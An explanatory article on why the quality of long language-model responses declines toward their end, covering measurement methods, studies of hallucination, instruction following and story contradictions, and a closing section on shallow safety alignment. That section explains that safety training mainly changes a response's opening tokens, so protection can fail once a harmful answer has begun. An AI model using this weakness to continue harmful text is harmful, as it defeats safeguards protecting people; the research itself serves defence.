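# Why the quality of a long AI response falls toward its end

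## How a model writes a long response, and how decline within it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The later parts of a long response are often worse than the earlier ones. Researchers have found more factual errors there, more broken instructions and, in some tests, weaker effects of safety training. The pattern has exceptions, and researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to the model's own earlier mistakes, others to attention spread over a growing text, to training on short outputs, or to later content being harder to get right. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a model generates text and exactly what each experiment counts.

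### Tokens and attention

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "jumps", which may be one token or two, "jump" and "s". A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens available to it, typically tens of thousands or more. The model uses the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. These steps repeat with the longer text until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

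The input to each calculation therefore has two parts: the prompt (the user's question, any instructions, any documents supplied) and everything the model has written up to that point. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a chain of next-token probabilities, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on a longer text than the one before. In ordinary generation, a model doesn't delete tokens it has already written. It can correct an earlier figure later in the response, but the wrong figure stays in the text it uses to calculate everything that follows.

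Attention is the part of the model that uses earlier text to help predict the next token. At the current position, the model scores each previous token for relevance, which it learns to do during training. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many attention "heads" do this in parallel, so one can track grammar, for example, while another tracks a name from the prompt. Because the total weight is fixed, a longer text can leave a smaller share of it for the prompt, an effect called attention dilution.

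### Training

Developers first train a model on very large amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts it to give the true token a higher probability. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a 50% chance and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. For example, the true next word after "The quick brown fox" is "jumps". Whatever the model predicted, the training procedure then supplies "The quick brown fox jumps" and scores the prediction of "over". This method is called teacher forcing, and it means that the model always predicts from the true preceding text during training. In use, the model has only its own text to continue, and researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

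After pre-training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on example responses. As in pre-training, the objective is next-token prediction with the true text supplied at every step, so the examples also determine which response lengths the model is trained on.

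In reinforcement learning, the model generates complete responses, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is right. Lambert explains that in training from human feedback, the reward usually applies to the whole response. A response that goes wrong only in its last paragraph therefore gets a single score that doesn't show where the fault lies.

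### Three lengths

Input length is the number of tokens in the prompt, and output length is the number of tokens in the finished response. The position of a token, sentence or step is its distance from the start of the response. If a model writes a 1,000-token summary of a 20,000-token report, then at token 900 of the summary the position is 900, while the model attends to nearly 20,900 tokens.

In many experiments these quantities grow together. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tasks in which a model carries out a prescribed procedure and writes down every step, at three output sizes. One task, Path Traversal, requires the model to list each city on a route. From the smallest size to the largest, the average output grows from about 500 tokens to 5,800, but the average prompt also grows, from 1,200 to 12,000, so a lower score could come from either. Countdown, a number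 puzzle in the same set, avoids this problem because its prompts average 5,600 tokens at all three sizes while its outputs grow from 500 to 6,500.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, used another way to vary document and summary length separately. They had models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, once in 100 to 200 words regardless of the document's length and once at up to 30% of its length. They then cut each summary into five equal parts, so position is measured as a share of the response. This makes averaging easy, but it groups together text from very different depths. The last fifth starts at word 120 in a 150-word summary and at word 1,200 in a 1,500-word one.

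*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) counts position only within the final answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the first item in their answer may come after thousands of tokens of their own text.

### Error rate per step and success over the whole response

The per-step error rate is the chance that a given step is wrong, measured at that step alone. Whole-response success is the chance that a response contains no errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that shows why the two must be measured separately. A model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If it makes a mistake at turn 10, every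 later total may be wrong even though each later addition is right. Step accuracy therefore counts a step as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Task accuracy requires that the model has made no mistakes so far.

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs an error, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. That chance falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, and the model will fail most tasks longer than that even if its reliability per step never changes. This length is about 69 steps when p is 99% and about 693 when p is 99.9%.

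Whole-response success can also hide a decline. Suppose two imaginary models each carry out 100 steps. Model A is 99% accurate at every step, while Model B's accuracy falls evenly from 99.5% at the first step to 98.5% at the last.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at step 1 | 99% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy at step 100 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Average errors, steps 1–50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Average errors, steps 51–100 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
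| Flawless responses | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Both models produce a flawless response about 36.6% of the time and average 99% accuracy over the whole response, so neither measure shows that only B declines. Detecting B's decline requires scoring the steps by position over a fair number of responses. Twenty responses from B would contain about seven or eight errors in their first halves and twelve or thirteen in their second halves, a gap that chance could easily produce.

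Real errors are seldom independent. When one mistake makes the next more likely, mistakes cluster in fewer responses, so a larger share of responses is flawless than if errors occurred independently at the same average rate. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and plot a hypothetical model with constant 99% accuracy beside the real ones.

### Short against long, early against late

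The easiest experiment is to give a model short and long tasks and compare the scores. Ye and colleagues count a Path Traversal response as correct only if the entire route is right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 98% of the problems at the smallest size, 77% at the middle size and 34% at the largest. Some of that fall would occur even at a constant error rate per step, because more steps give more chances to err. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the error rate implied by the first score predicts about 92% at the middle size and 79% at the largest. The observed fall is much steeper, so something other than the number of steps also lowered the scores. That could be position in the response, but the prompt also grew tenfold, which is an equally plausible cause.

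When models choose how much to write, short and long responses also differ in other ways. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts contradictions in fiction by several models and finds that the number rises roughly in line with length. A constant error rate would produce the same pattern, so the rise doesn't show that later pages are worse. All of GPT-4o's stories stayed within 3,000 words, while about nine in ten of those by GPT-5 in its reasoning mode exceeded 6,000, so comparing stories by length partly compares different models.

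When a model works as an agent, acting through software tools over many steps, its run may be long because some steps failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs would then contain more errors than short ones even if the agent were equally reliable at every step.

Comparing early and late parts of the same response removes most of these differences, because the prompt, the model and the total length are the same for every part. Ye and colleagues did this by dividing the correct output into four equal segments and testing the model on each one separately, giving it the correct text of all preceding segments. This also keeps the model's own earlier mistakes out of the measurement. Leaving them in would measure what a user receives, but it would mix the effect of position with the effect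 of those mistakes.

The content may still change over the course of a response, as when the last steps of a plan depend on more conditions than the first. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, avoids this problem by using meaningless text. The model copies a string of random words and replaces some of them according to a list of rules, so the words near the end are no harder in themselves than those near the start. The analysis estimates a separate effect for each combination of text length and word position, so that, for example, the 500th word of a short text can be compared with the 500th word of a long one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) instead keeps the content the same across short and long answers, comparing answers to single questions with answers to one longer question that covers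 the same facts in sequence.

### Ways of scoring a part

To score part of a response, evaluators must first decide what counts as one unit. Amit and colleagues use the smallest piece with its own meaning, such as one entry in a matrix. A token-by-token score might give −130 partial credit when the right entry is 135, and a single score for the whole matrix wouldn't show how many entries were right.

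Ordinary prose has no such entries, so researchers often break it into "atomic facts", the smallest claims that can stand alone, and judge each one true or false. A sentence that gives a person's birthplace and profession contains two atomic facts. Another language model commonly does both the splitting and the judging, and Amit and colleagues warn that each step adds its own errors.

Yang and colleagues checked summaries against their source documents. They split each summary sentence into atomic facts, had a second model rate how strongly each passage of the document supports each fact, and kept the highest rating. Because each rating considers only one passage, a correct statement that draws on several may score badly. If such statements are more common near the end of a summary, the method will exaggerate the decline.

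When a task has exactly one right answer, a program can score the response by fixed rules, without a second model. But the program has to align the response with the right answer correctly. If a model skips one item in a list and gets everything else right, a program that compares items by position will mark every later item wrong, and a single slip will look like a collapse at the end. Kutomanov re-examined an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and found that at most 16% of the failures in the original line-by-line count were wrong replacements by a model that had kept its place in the text. In the rest, the model had lost its place or the old method could not match the lines properly. Amit and colleagues tried a more forgiving alignment and got higher scores on all their tasks, but they kept the strict count for their main results because a correct number in the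 wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number. The strict count is reasonable for judging a finished product, but it counts the same slip many times when the aim is to measure whether each step becomes less reliable.

The remaining method is to have a language model judge the text by looking for errors directly. This works on almost any kind of text, but the judge's accuracy can vary with an error's position. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested two judges on errors at different places in long responses. GPT-4o missed more errors in the middle than at either end, and more in longer responses. A smaller model trained to score responses did best on errors near the end, so it could report a decline only because it missed more errors at the beginning.

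## Evidence that accuracy and rule-following fall with position

Evidence that errors gather late in a response goes back at least to 2023, when Min, Krishna and colleagues published FActScore, a method that checks the atomic facts in model-written biographies against a reliable source. They found that facts later in the text were more often wrong. Yang and colleagues then studied where hallucinations, or statements that the source document does not support, occur in summaries.

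### Hallucinations in long summaries

The study covers four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini. The first three are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini. All four summarised Wikipedia articles, and Llama also summarised scientific preprints, biomedical papers and government reports.

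The score for each fifth of a summary is the average support rating of its atomic facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues define sensitivity as the average score of the first four parts minus the score of the last part, multiplied by 100. A positive number means the end is less faithful than the rest. For Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the scores in the paper's main text are 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The first four average about 0.718, so sensitivity is 10.8.

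The paper's appendix lists the same five numbers under GPT-4o mini. For Llama, it lists 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. A second appendix table has the same Llama figures, so the main text probably has the wrong label. The last part scores lowest in both rows, so the finding is the same under either label. The figures below follow the appendix.

The scores depend heavily on the checker, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the facts are false. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 check Llama's long summaries by another method, overall faithfulness was between 79% and 87%, well above the averages here. Comparing the scores of different parts is more informative. Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o mini each wrote long summaries at eight source lengths, and the last part scored lowest or tied for lowest in 23 of those 24 cases.

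Yang and colleagues conclude that the decline is worse in long summaries than in short ones, citing sentence-by-sentence plots in which scores drop below 0.6 around the 45th sentence. Their sensitivity figures, averaged here over the eight source lengths, are less clear.

| Model | Average sensitivity, short summaries | Average sensitivity, long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
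| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The gap grew in two models and shrank in the other two. The short summaries averaged only about 150 to 290 words for 7,000-token articles, so a weaker ending doesn't require a very long response. The four models' "long" summaries of the same articles averaged between 751 and 925 words, although the prompt requested 1,400 to 1,750. Yang and colleagues also discarded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which happened often when they requested more words, so their results describe responses that had not obviously broken down.

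Mistral is the exception, but only in its long summaries. At six of the eight source lengths, the last part of these summaries did as well as the average of the other parts, or better, and the first part was often the weakest. Its short summaries got worse at the end at seven of the eight lengths.

Llama's sensitivity was above zero for all four kinds of document at every source length. Outside Wikipedia, though, the scores did not fall steadily. In long summaries of government reports, the five parts averaged about 0.82, 0.86, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.80. Sensitivity compares the end with everything before it, so it is positive here even though the end scored only slightly lower than the beginning.

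### Human summaries, attention and remedies

Yang and colleagues used the same method to score human-written summaries of news articles, to test whether all summaries end this way because writers put the main points first and leave minor details for last. Scores for the human summaries dipped around the middle and recovered by the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6 in the final segment. This result counts against that explanation, and against the possibility that the scoring method automatically marks down endings. However, the test covers one model and one collection of news stories, and people write news highlights in a different form from a model's 800-word summary.

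Yang and colleagues then compared attention in Llama, which showed the decline, and Mistral, which mostly did not. They divided the document and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the other two, while in Mistral all three were similar. They also report that in most models, though not in Mistral, attention shifted towards the model's own text as the summary grew.

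The idea came from research on models that describe images, where hallucinations also tend to come late. However, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that cropping the image or adding detail to the prompt made them appear earlier. The comparison of Llama and Mistral fits the attention explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the two models differ in their training data and in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues did not alter the attention weights directly to see whether the errors changed. The explanation would also have to account for the decline in Mistral's short summaries.

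Finally, they tried four remedies on Llama's long summaries of 7,000-token articles:

| Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise in chunks, then merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention (MInference) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
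| Model trained on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Decoding that favours the source (AdaCAD) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Chunking worked best, raising the last part's score from 0.64 to 0.75. The model summarised 2,048 tokens at a time and then merged the partial summaries in stages. This makes chunking useful, but it doesn't identify the cause of the decline, because several things changed at once. The model read less text in each call, wrote less in most of them, and did the final merge from summaries instead of the document.

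AdaCAD, which adjusts token probabilities to give the source document more influence, improved the first four parts of the summaries but left the last unchanged. LongWriter is hard to compare with the rest because its summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times the length of Llama's, so their final fifth starts after many more words.

### Instructions at set points in a long output

A model can get its facts right and still fail to follow the user's instructions. *LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with documents made of many numbered or dated sections, such as a diary with an entry for every week of the year or a plan for a 100-floor skyscraper. It attaches special instructions to some sections. A skyscraper prompt might require an aerial gym on floor 34, a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9, and a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th upwards. It then checks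 each of those floors in the response.

This design suits the question well because the prompts are short, so the model itself writes almost all of the text in its context. Wu and colleagues also choose the floors and dates at random, so late instructions are no harder in themselves than early ones. The tasks call for responses of about 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models of up to 72 billion parameters.

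Wu and colleagues found that models followed the early instructions best, and that accuracy fell gradually once the text passed about 4,000 tokens and further as it approached 16,000. They plot this against "sequence length" within each task, which appears to mean position in the output. The curves are moving averages, which hide how much the results vary.

Early stopping complicates the picture. A model that finishes at floor 60 leaves every instruction for floors 61 to 100 unfulfilled. If the curves count those as failures, accuracy would fall with position even in a model that obeyed every instruction it reached. The overall results suggest that this matters a great deal:

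| Llama 3.1 70B | 16,000-token tasks | 32,000-token tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Required sections written | 79.3% | 63.1% |
| Instructions followed, out of all | 29.2% | 26.3% |
| Instructions followed, out of those whose section exists | 34.4% | 43.3% |

The last row rises in all eleven models that Wu and colleagues tested at both lengths, while the middle row falls in ten of them. So the longer tasks have lower totals mainly because models leave out more of the sections, and the totals can't be used as evidence of a decline with position. The rise in the last row doesn't rule out such a decline, though, because a model that stops early has only its early sections graded.

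Some other problems in these outputs look more like monotony than forgetfulness. About 45% of the long outputs contained significant repetition. In a diary set in San Francisco, the model recorded warm weather through December, although Wu and colleagues expected temperatures to vary over the year.

### Scores that fall as the requested length rises

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how much response length varies when a model gets the same prompt several times, but it also tests rule-following in requests for up to 500 sections. Randomly chosen sections each had to begin with a given letter, include a given keyword and follow a given theme. In the 500-section task, 100 sections had these constraints, and no model delivered more than 40 of them correctly. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 sections than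 when asked for 200.

He and colleagues plot these results against the total number of sections, so the graphs don't show where in a response the failures occur. Many of the missing sections were probably never written. When asked for a 100-chapter story, GPT-4o mini wrote 7 chapters on average, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. Even LongWriter, which was trained for long outputs, averaged 45. Other responses skipped ahead, including one story that jumped from chapter 10 to chapter 40.

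In one example, a response that tells a story gets worse as it goes on. The first 18 chapters read normally. The grammar starts to break down in chapters 19 and 20, and chapter 21 turns into a long chain of near-synonyms such as "greatly esteemed highly revered". One example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

He and colleagues also tracked attention to the prompt's constraints in two small Qwen models. In both, it rose sharply at the start of each new section. In one model, these peaks later faded, and the text then became repetitive. In the other, an unusually large spike came just before the model skipped to the final section. He and colleagues describe these traces as correlational and name other possible causes, including training data with few long examples.

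The remedy is software that blocks the end-of-text token until the last section and makes the next section's title more likely once the current section is long enough. With this software, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote an average of 15,651 words in the 100-section task, against 445 without it. A judge model gave the stories the same quality score, 86.7%, in both cases. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from ending too soon. However, the judge scored each story as a whole and could have missed a decline in the later chapters.

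The tested models are from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the open ones have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two DeepSeek models are much larger.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, cover a wider range of work at more modest lengths. Their seven tasks include fixing the style of Python code, writing a biography from a list of facts, and answering questions about a sales table in a report. Each comes in four versions, with target lengths of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The models are mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025, with sizes from about 3 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Nearly all of them score lower at each step up in length, and every one scores lower at 8,000 tokens than at 1,000. Four of the stronger ones, scored out of 100, did as follows:

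| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama 4 (128 experts) | 55.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 42.1 |

These scores are for whole responses, so they don't show where the errors fall. The longer versions contain more material, such as more lines of faulty code or more sales records, which makes the task harder. Xiao and colleagues also deduct points for missing the target length, which GPT-4o in particular tends to undershoot. They combine the partial scores for each task with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest score. A response that scores 0.9 for content and 0.3 for length gets 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

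Xiao and colleagues also sorted the failures in 1,400 responses by one model, Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode. The most common type, at 30.4%, was carrying out the easy parts of a prompt and ignoring the hard ones. In another 17.0%, the model never finished reasoning, which left too little room for the answer. The category closest to a decline with position, "stepwise deviation", made up only 14.0%. In these failures, the model follows its instructions less and less well as the output grows.

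### Contradictions in long stories

Stories are a different test because each new page has to agree with everything before it, so the number of facts a model could contradict grows with the story. Even a model that was equally careful throughout might therefore contradict itself more often towards the end.

*Lost in Stories* found that contradictions clustered around the middle of a story, between 40% and 60% of the way through, rather than becoming more common towards the end. The study recorded where each contradiction appeared in stories of up to about 10,000 words by models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average positions of seven types of error ranged from 12% for slips in narrative perspective to 49% for contradictory dates and times. An even spread would give an average of 50%, so these errors lean towards the first half.

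A model's uncertainty may matter more than position. In two Qwen3 models, passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, meaning the models spread their probability over more possible next tokens. The checker may also have missed late errors. In a test with 1,000 planted contradictions, it found 55%, while two professional novelists found 17%. Strong models make few detectable errors. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 per story, so the evidence on where its contradictions occur comes from roughly 180 of them in 1,990 stories.

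Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to 100,000 words with two current models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They first had to deal with a measurement problem: a judge that reads a whole novel can't list every contradiction in it, which can make longer stories look more consistent than they are. When they scored complete stories from an earlier version of their system, reported errors per word fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and fell further at 100,000 words.

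They therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surface in about the last 10,000 words. In a separate check with planted contradictions, the judge did not get worse at finding them as the preceding text grew to 100,000 words. Wan and Chen compared two ways of writing. In one, the model sees only the outline and a running summary as it writes each chapter, and updates the summary afterward. In the other, it keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot points, and can look up earlier chapters.

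| Contradictions per 10,000 words, near the end | 10K-word story | 20K | 50K | 100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With running summaries, most of the increase in the rate comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Part of that increase is due to how the lengths are compared, because the "last 10,000 words" of a 10,000-word story are the entire story, including an opening that has little earlier text to contradict. From 20,000 to 100,000 words, the rate rises by only 8% for DeepSeek and 4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the text before the final chapters is about five or more times as long. With the structured record, the rate is lower at 100,000 words than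 at 20,000.

The experiment measures the ends of long stories, not the ends of long responses, because each chapter comes from a new call and the model's earlier prose is not in the prompt. When errors increase under the running summary, a likely reason is that the summary dropped or altered a detail that a later chapter needed. Wan and Chen tested stories written in a single call only at 10,000 words, partly because models had trouble reaching even that length. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts came within 20% of the target, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

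The counts in the two story studies can be safely compared only within each study. Wan and Chen's judge flagged about fifty times as many types of contradiction per word in GPT-5.6 Luna's single-call stories as the *Lost in Stories* checker flagged in GPT-5's. A difference that large probably comes mostly from the judges.

### A very small decline in translation

In document translation, the source text determines what each sentence should say, so researchers can correct for how hard each one is to translate. *Enhancing Document-level Translation of Large Language Model via Translation Mixed-instructions* (2024) reported that language models adapted for translation struggled with sentences in the middle and at the end of a document. Training on a mixture of shorter and longer passages made quality consistent for documents of up to 2,048 tokens.

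*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) finds that translation quality falls very little with position in newer systems. After correcting for difficulty, the rank correlation between a segment's position and its quality was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. This means the later of two randomly chosen segments is the worse translation about 51.5% of the time, ignoring ties. The correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.0006), and the correction made it stronger for systems based on Llama 4 Scout. But the effect is too small to matter much in practice, and the paper concludes that position no longer limits the quality of document translation with current long-context models.

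This result limits how far findings from summaries generalise. A translator always has a specific source sentence to work from, whereas a summariser has to choose its content from the whole document, and a model planning the 80th floor of a skyscraper has to apply an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier.

### Declines within a response and declines inferred from totals

The best-supported decline within a response is in summaries, which become less faithful to their sources at the end. This decline appears in several models and four kinds of document, but not in human summaries scored the same way. The evidence comes from small models from 2024 and texts mostly under 1,000 words. The curves from Wu and colleagues are direct evidence that rule-following also declines with position, but the size of that decline is uncertain because many responses stopped early.

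Both He and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues report falling scores for whole responses. These scores show that models complete less of a longer task, but a decline within the response can only be inferred from them. In stories of up to 10,000 words, contradictions do not build up at the end, and the results for longer stories come from many separate calls. None of these studies measures errors by position within single responses of tens of thousands of words from a 2026 model, so the size of the decline in the newest systems is still unknown.

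## Whether safe behaviour weakens later in a response

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful content. Developers usually do it with the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teach a model to follow instructions. To study whether its effect lasts to the end of a response, most researchers have measured alignment depth, which is how far into a response safety training still changes the model's token probabilities. Few have counted unsafe passages by their position in the response.

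### Measuring alignment depth

Researchers take two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after it, and give both the same prompt and the same response text. At each position, they compare the two sets of next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(t) = Σ P_after(v) × ln [P_after(v) / P_before(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two versions agree exactly, and it grows as they differ. Suppose the original model gives "I" a 10% chance of opening the response, and the trained model gives it 95%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.0. If the original model gives a token a 60% chance at position 200 and the trained model gives it 62%, the divergence there is below 0.001.

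*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pre-trained models they were built from. The comparison used 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. In both pairs of models, the chat version's token predictions diverged from the pre-trained model's much more over the first few tokens of the answer than later. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

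Refusals also tend to open in the same way. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the original models, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models could already continue a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the opening words.

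A low divergence at late positions means protection can fail once an unsafe response has started. It doesn't mean the trained models tend to drift into unsafe text, because they would almost never have written these harmful answers themselves. The divergence also reflects everything else that chat training changed, such as tone and format.

### Newer measurements

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect on unsafe text directly. For each token of an unsafe response, they define per-token suppression as

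δ(t) = log P_before(token t) − log P_after(token t)

A positive value means that training made the unsafe token less likely. Three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters that had lost their built-in safeguards were retrained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and makes the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Standard DPO uses the pairs in random order, while the new version moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. Each stage measures change from the model that the previous stage produced.

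At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. With natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely under standard DPO and about 8,100 times less likely under the staged version. So even the standard method had an effect well past the opening words. Staged training also reduced the average rate of harmful responses on three unfamiliar sets of prompts from 23.5% to 9.9%.

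However, total suppression rose about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold rise at positions 20 to 100. The staged method therefore strengthened the effect throughout the text rather than shifting it towards later tokens. The measurements cover 200 unsafe responses and stop at position 128, or roughly 100 words, so they don't show what happens in a response of several pages.

Some newer models write an assessment of the request before they answer it, which changes where safety training has its effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared a safety-trained model of this kind with a version that had learned the same format without safety training. The difference between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that announces the decision, and then faded. Both versions differed from the original model at every position, because the original had not learned to assess requests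 first. Comparing the safety-trained model only with the original would therefore have made the effect of safety training seem to extend much further into the response than it did.

The same caution applies to *SAVeR²* (2026), which trained a model to reason about safety and found that it diverged strongly from the original model throughout its responses to harmful prompts. It diverged very little on general prompts, so the training had not simply changed the model's style everywhere. Some of the lasting difference could still come from a new way of writing about harmful requests. Even so, the two results show that safety training does not have to act mainly on the first few tokens.

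### Why training changes late tokens so little

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People rarely write examples in which a response starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses, so supervised fine-tuning seldom teaches a model to recover from a harmful beginning. This gap is closely related to exposure bias. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalised for continuing one badly. When Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, the divergence at later positions increased.

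Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training would favour early tokens even when the example is a complete refusal. Their explanation rests on autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue a text in the way it has begun. It works as follows:

1. The training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that request". At the first token, the original model was likely to start answering, so it gives the refusal a low probability.
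2. Under teacher forcing, the model then receives the true opening, "I cannot help with". The original model already gives a high probability to the words that usually follow.
3. The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the prediction was. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The push is 0.99 when p is 1%, but only 0.01 when p is 99%.
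4. The first update therefore mostly changes the opening tokens. The later tokens remain predictable, so the next update changes them little as well, and the same happens at every further step.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The proof assumes that, after some position, the original model gives every next token in the training response a probability arbitrarily close to 1. They measured these probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful instructions that each had a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off. Lyu and colleagues call values around 0.5 high for open-ended text, and say the results support a softer version of the assumption without verifying it.

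That gap weakens the proof, which relies on a limit of 2ε on how strongly the probabilities respond to a change in the model's scores (the squared size of the matrix of derivatives). When p is 0.5, the limit is 1, but the quantity is always below 1 anyway, so the proof guarantees nothing. Training also still pushes up the correct token's score half as strongly as it can. Individual tokens may be much more predictable than the average, but the measurements support only the weaker claim that the model learns less from later tokens.

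Separate evidence supports the premise that text becomes more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the effective number of possible next tokens shrinks as a response continues, both before and after alignment training. Replacing the model's own text with random tokens made the number jump, but it fell again as the model continued.

A second proof concerns training that scores the whole response for harm. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers the expected harm of the finished response, given the tokens written so far. A token affects training only to the extent that choosing a different one would change this expectation. If the words "I cannot" reduce the expected harm to zero and nothing later can raise it, every later token has a training signal of exactly zero. Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment when the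 opening determines whether a response is harmful.

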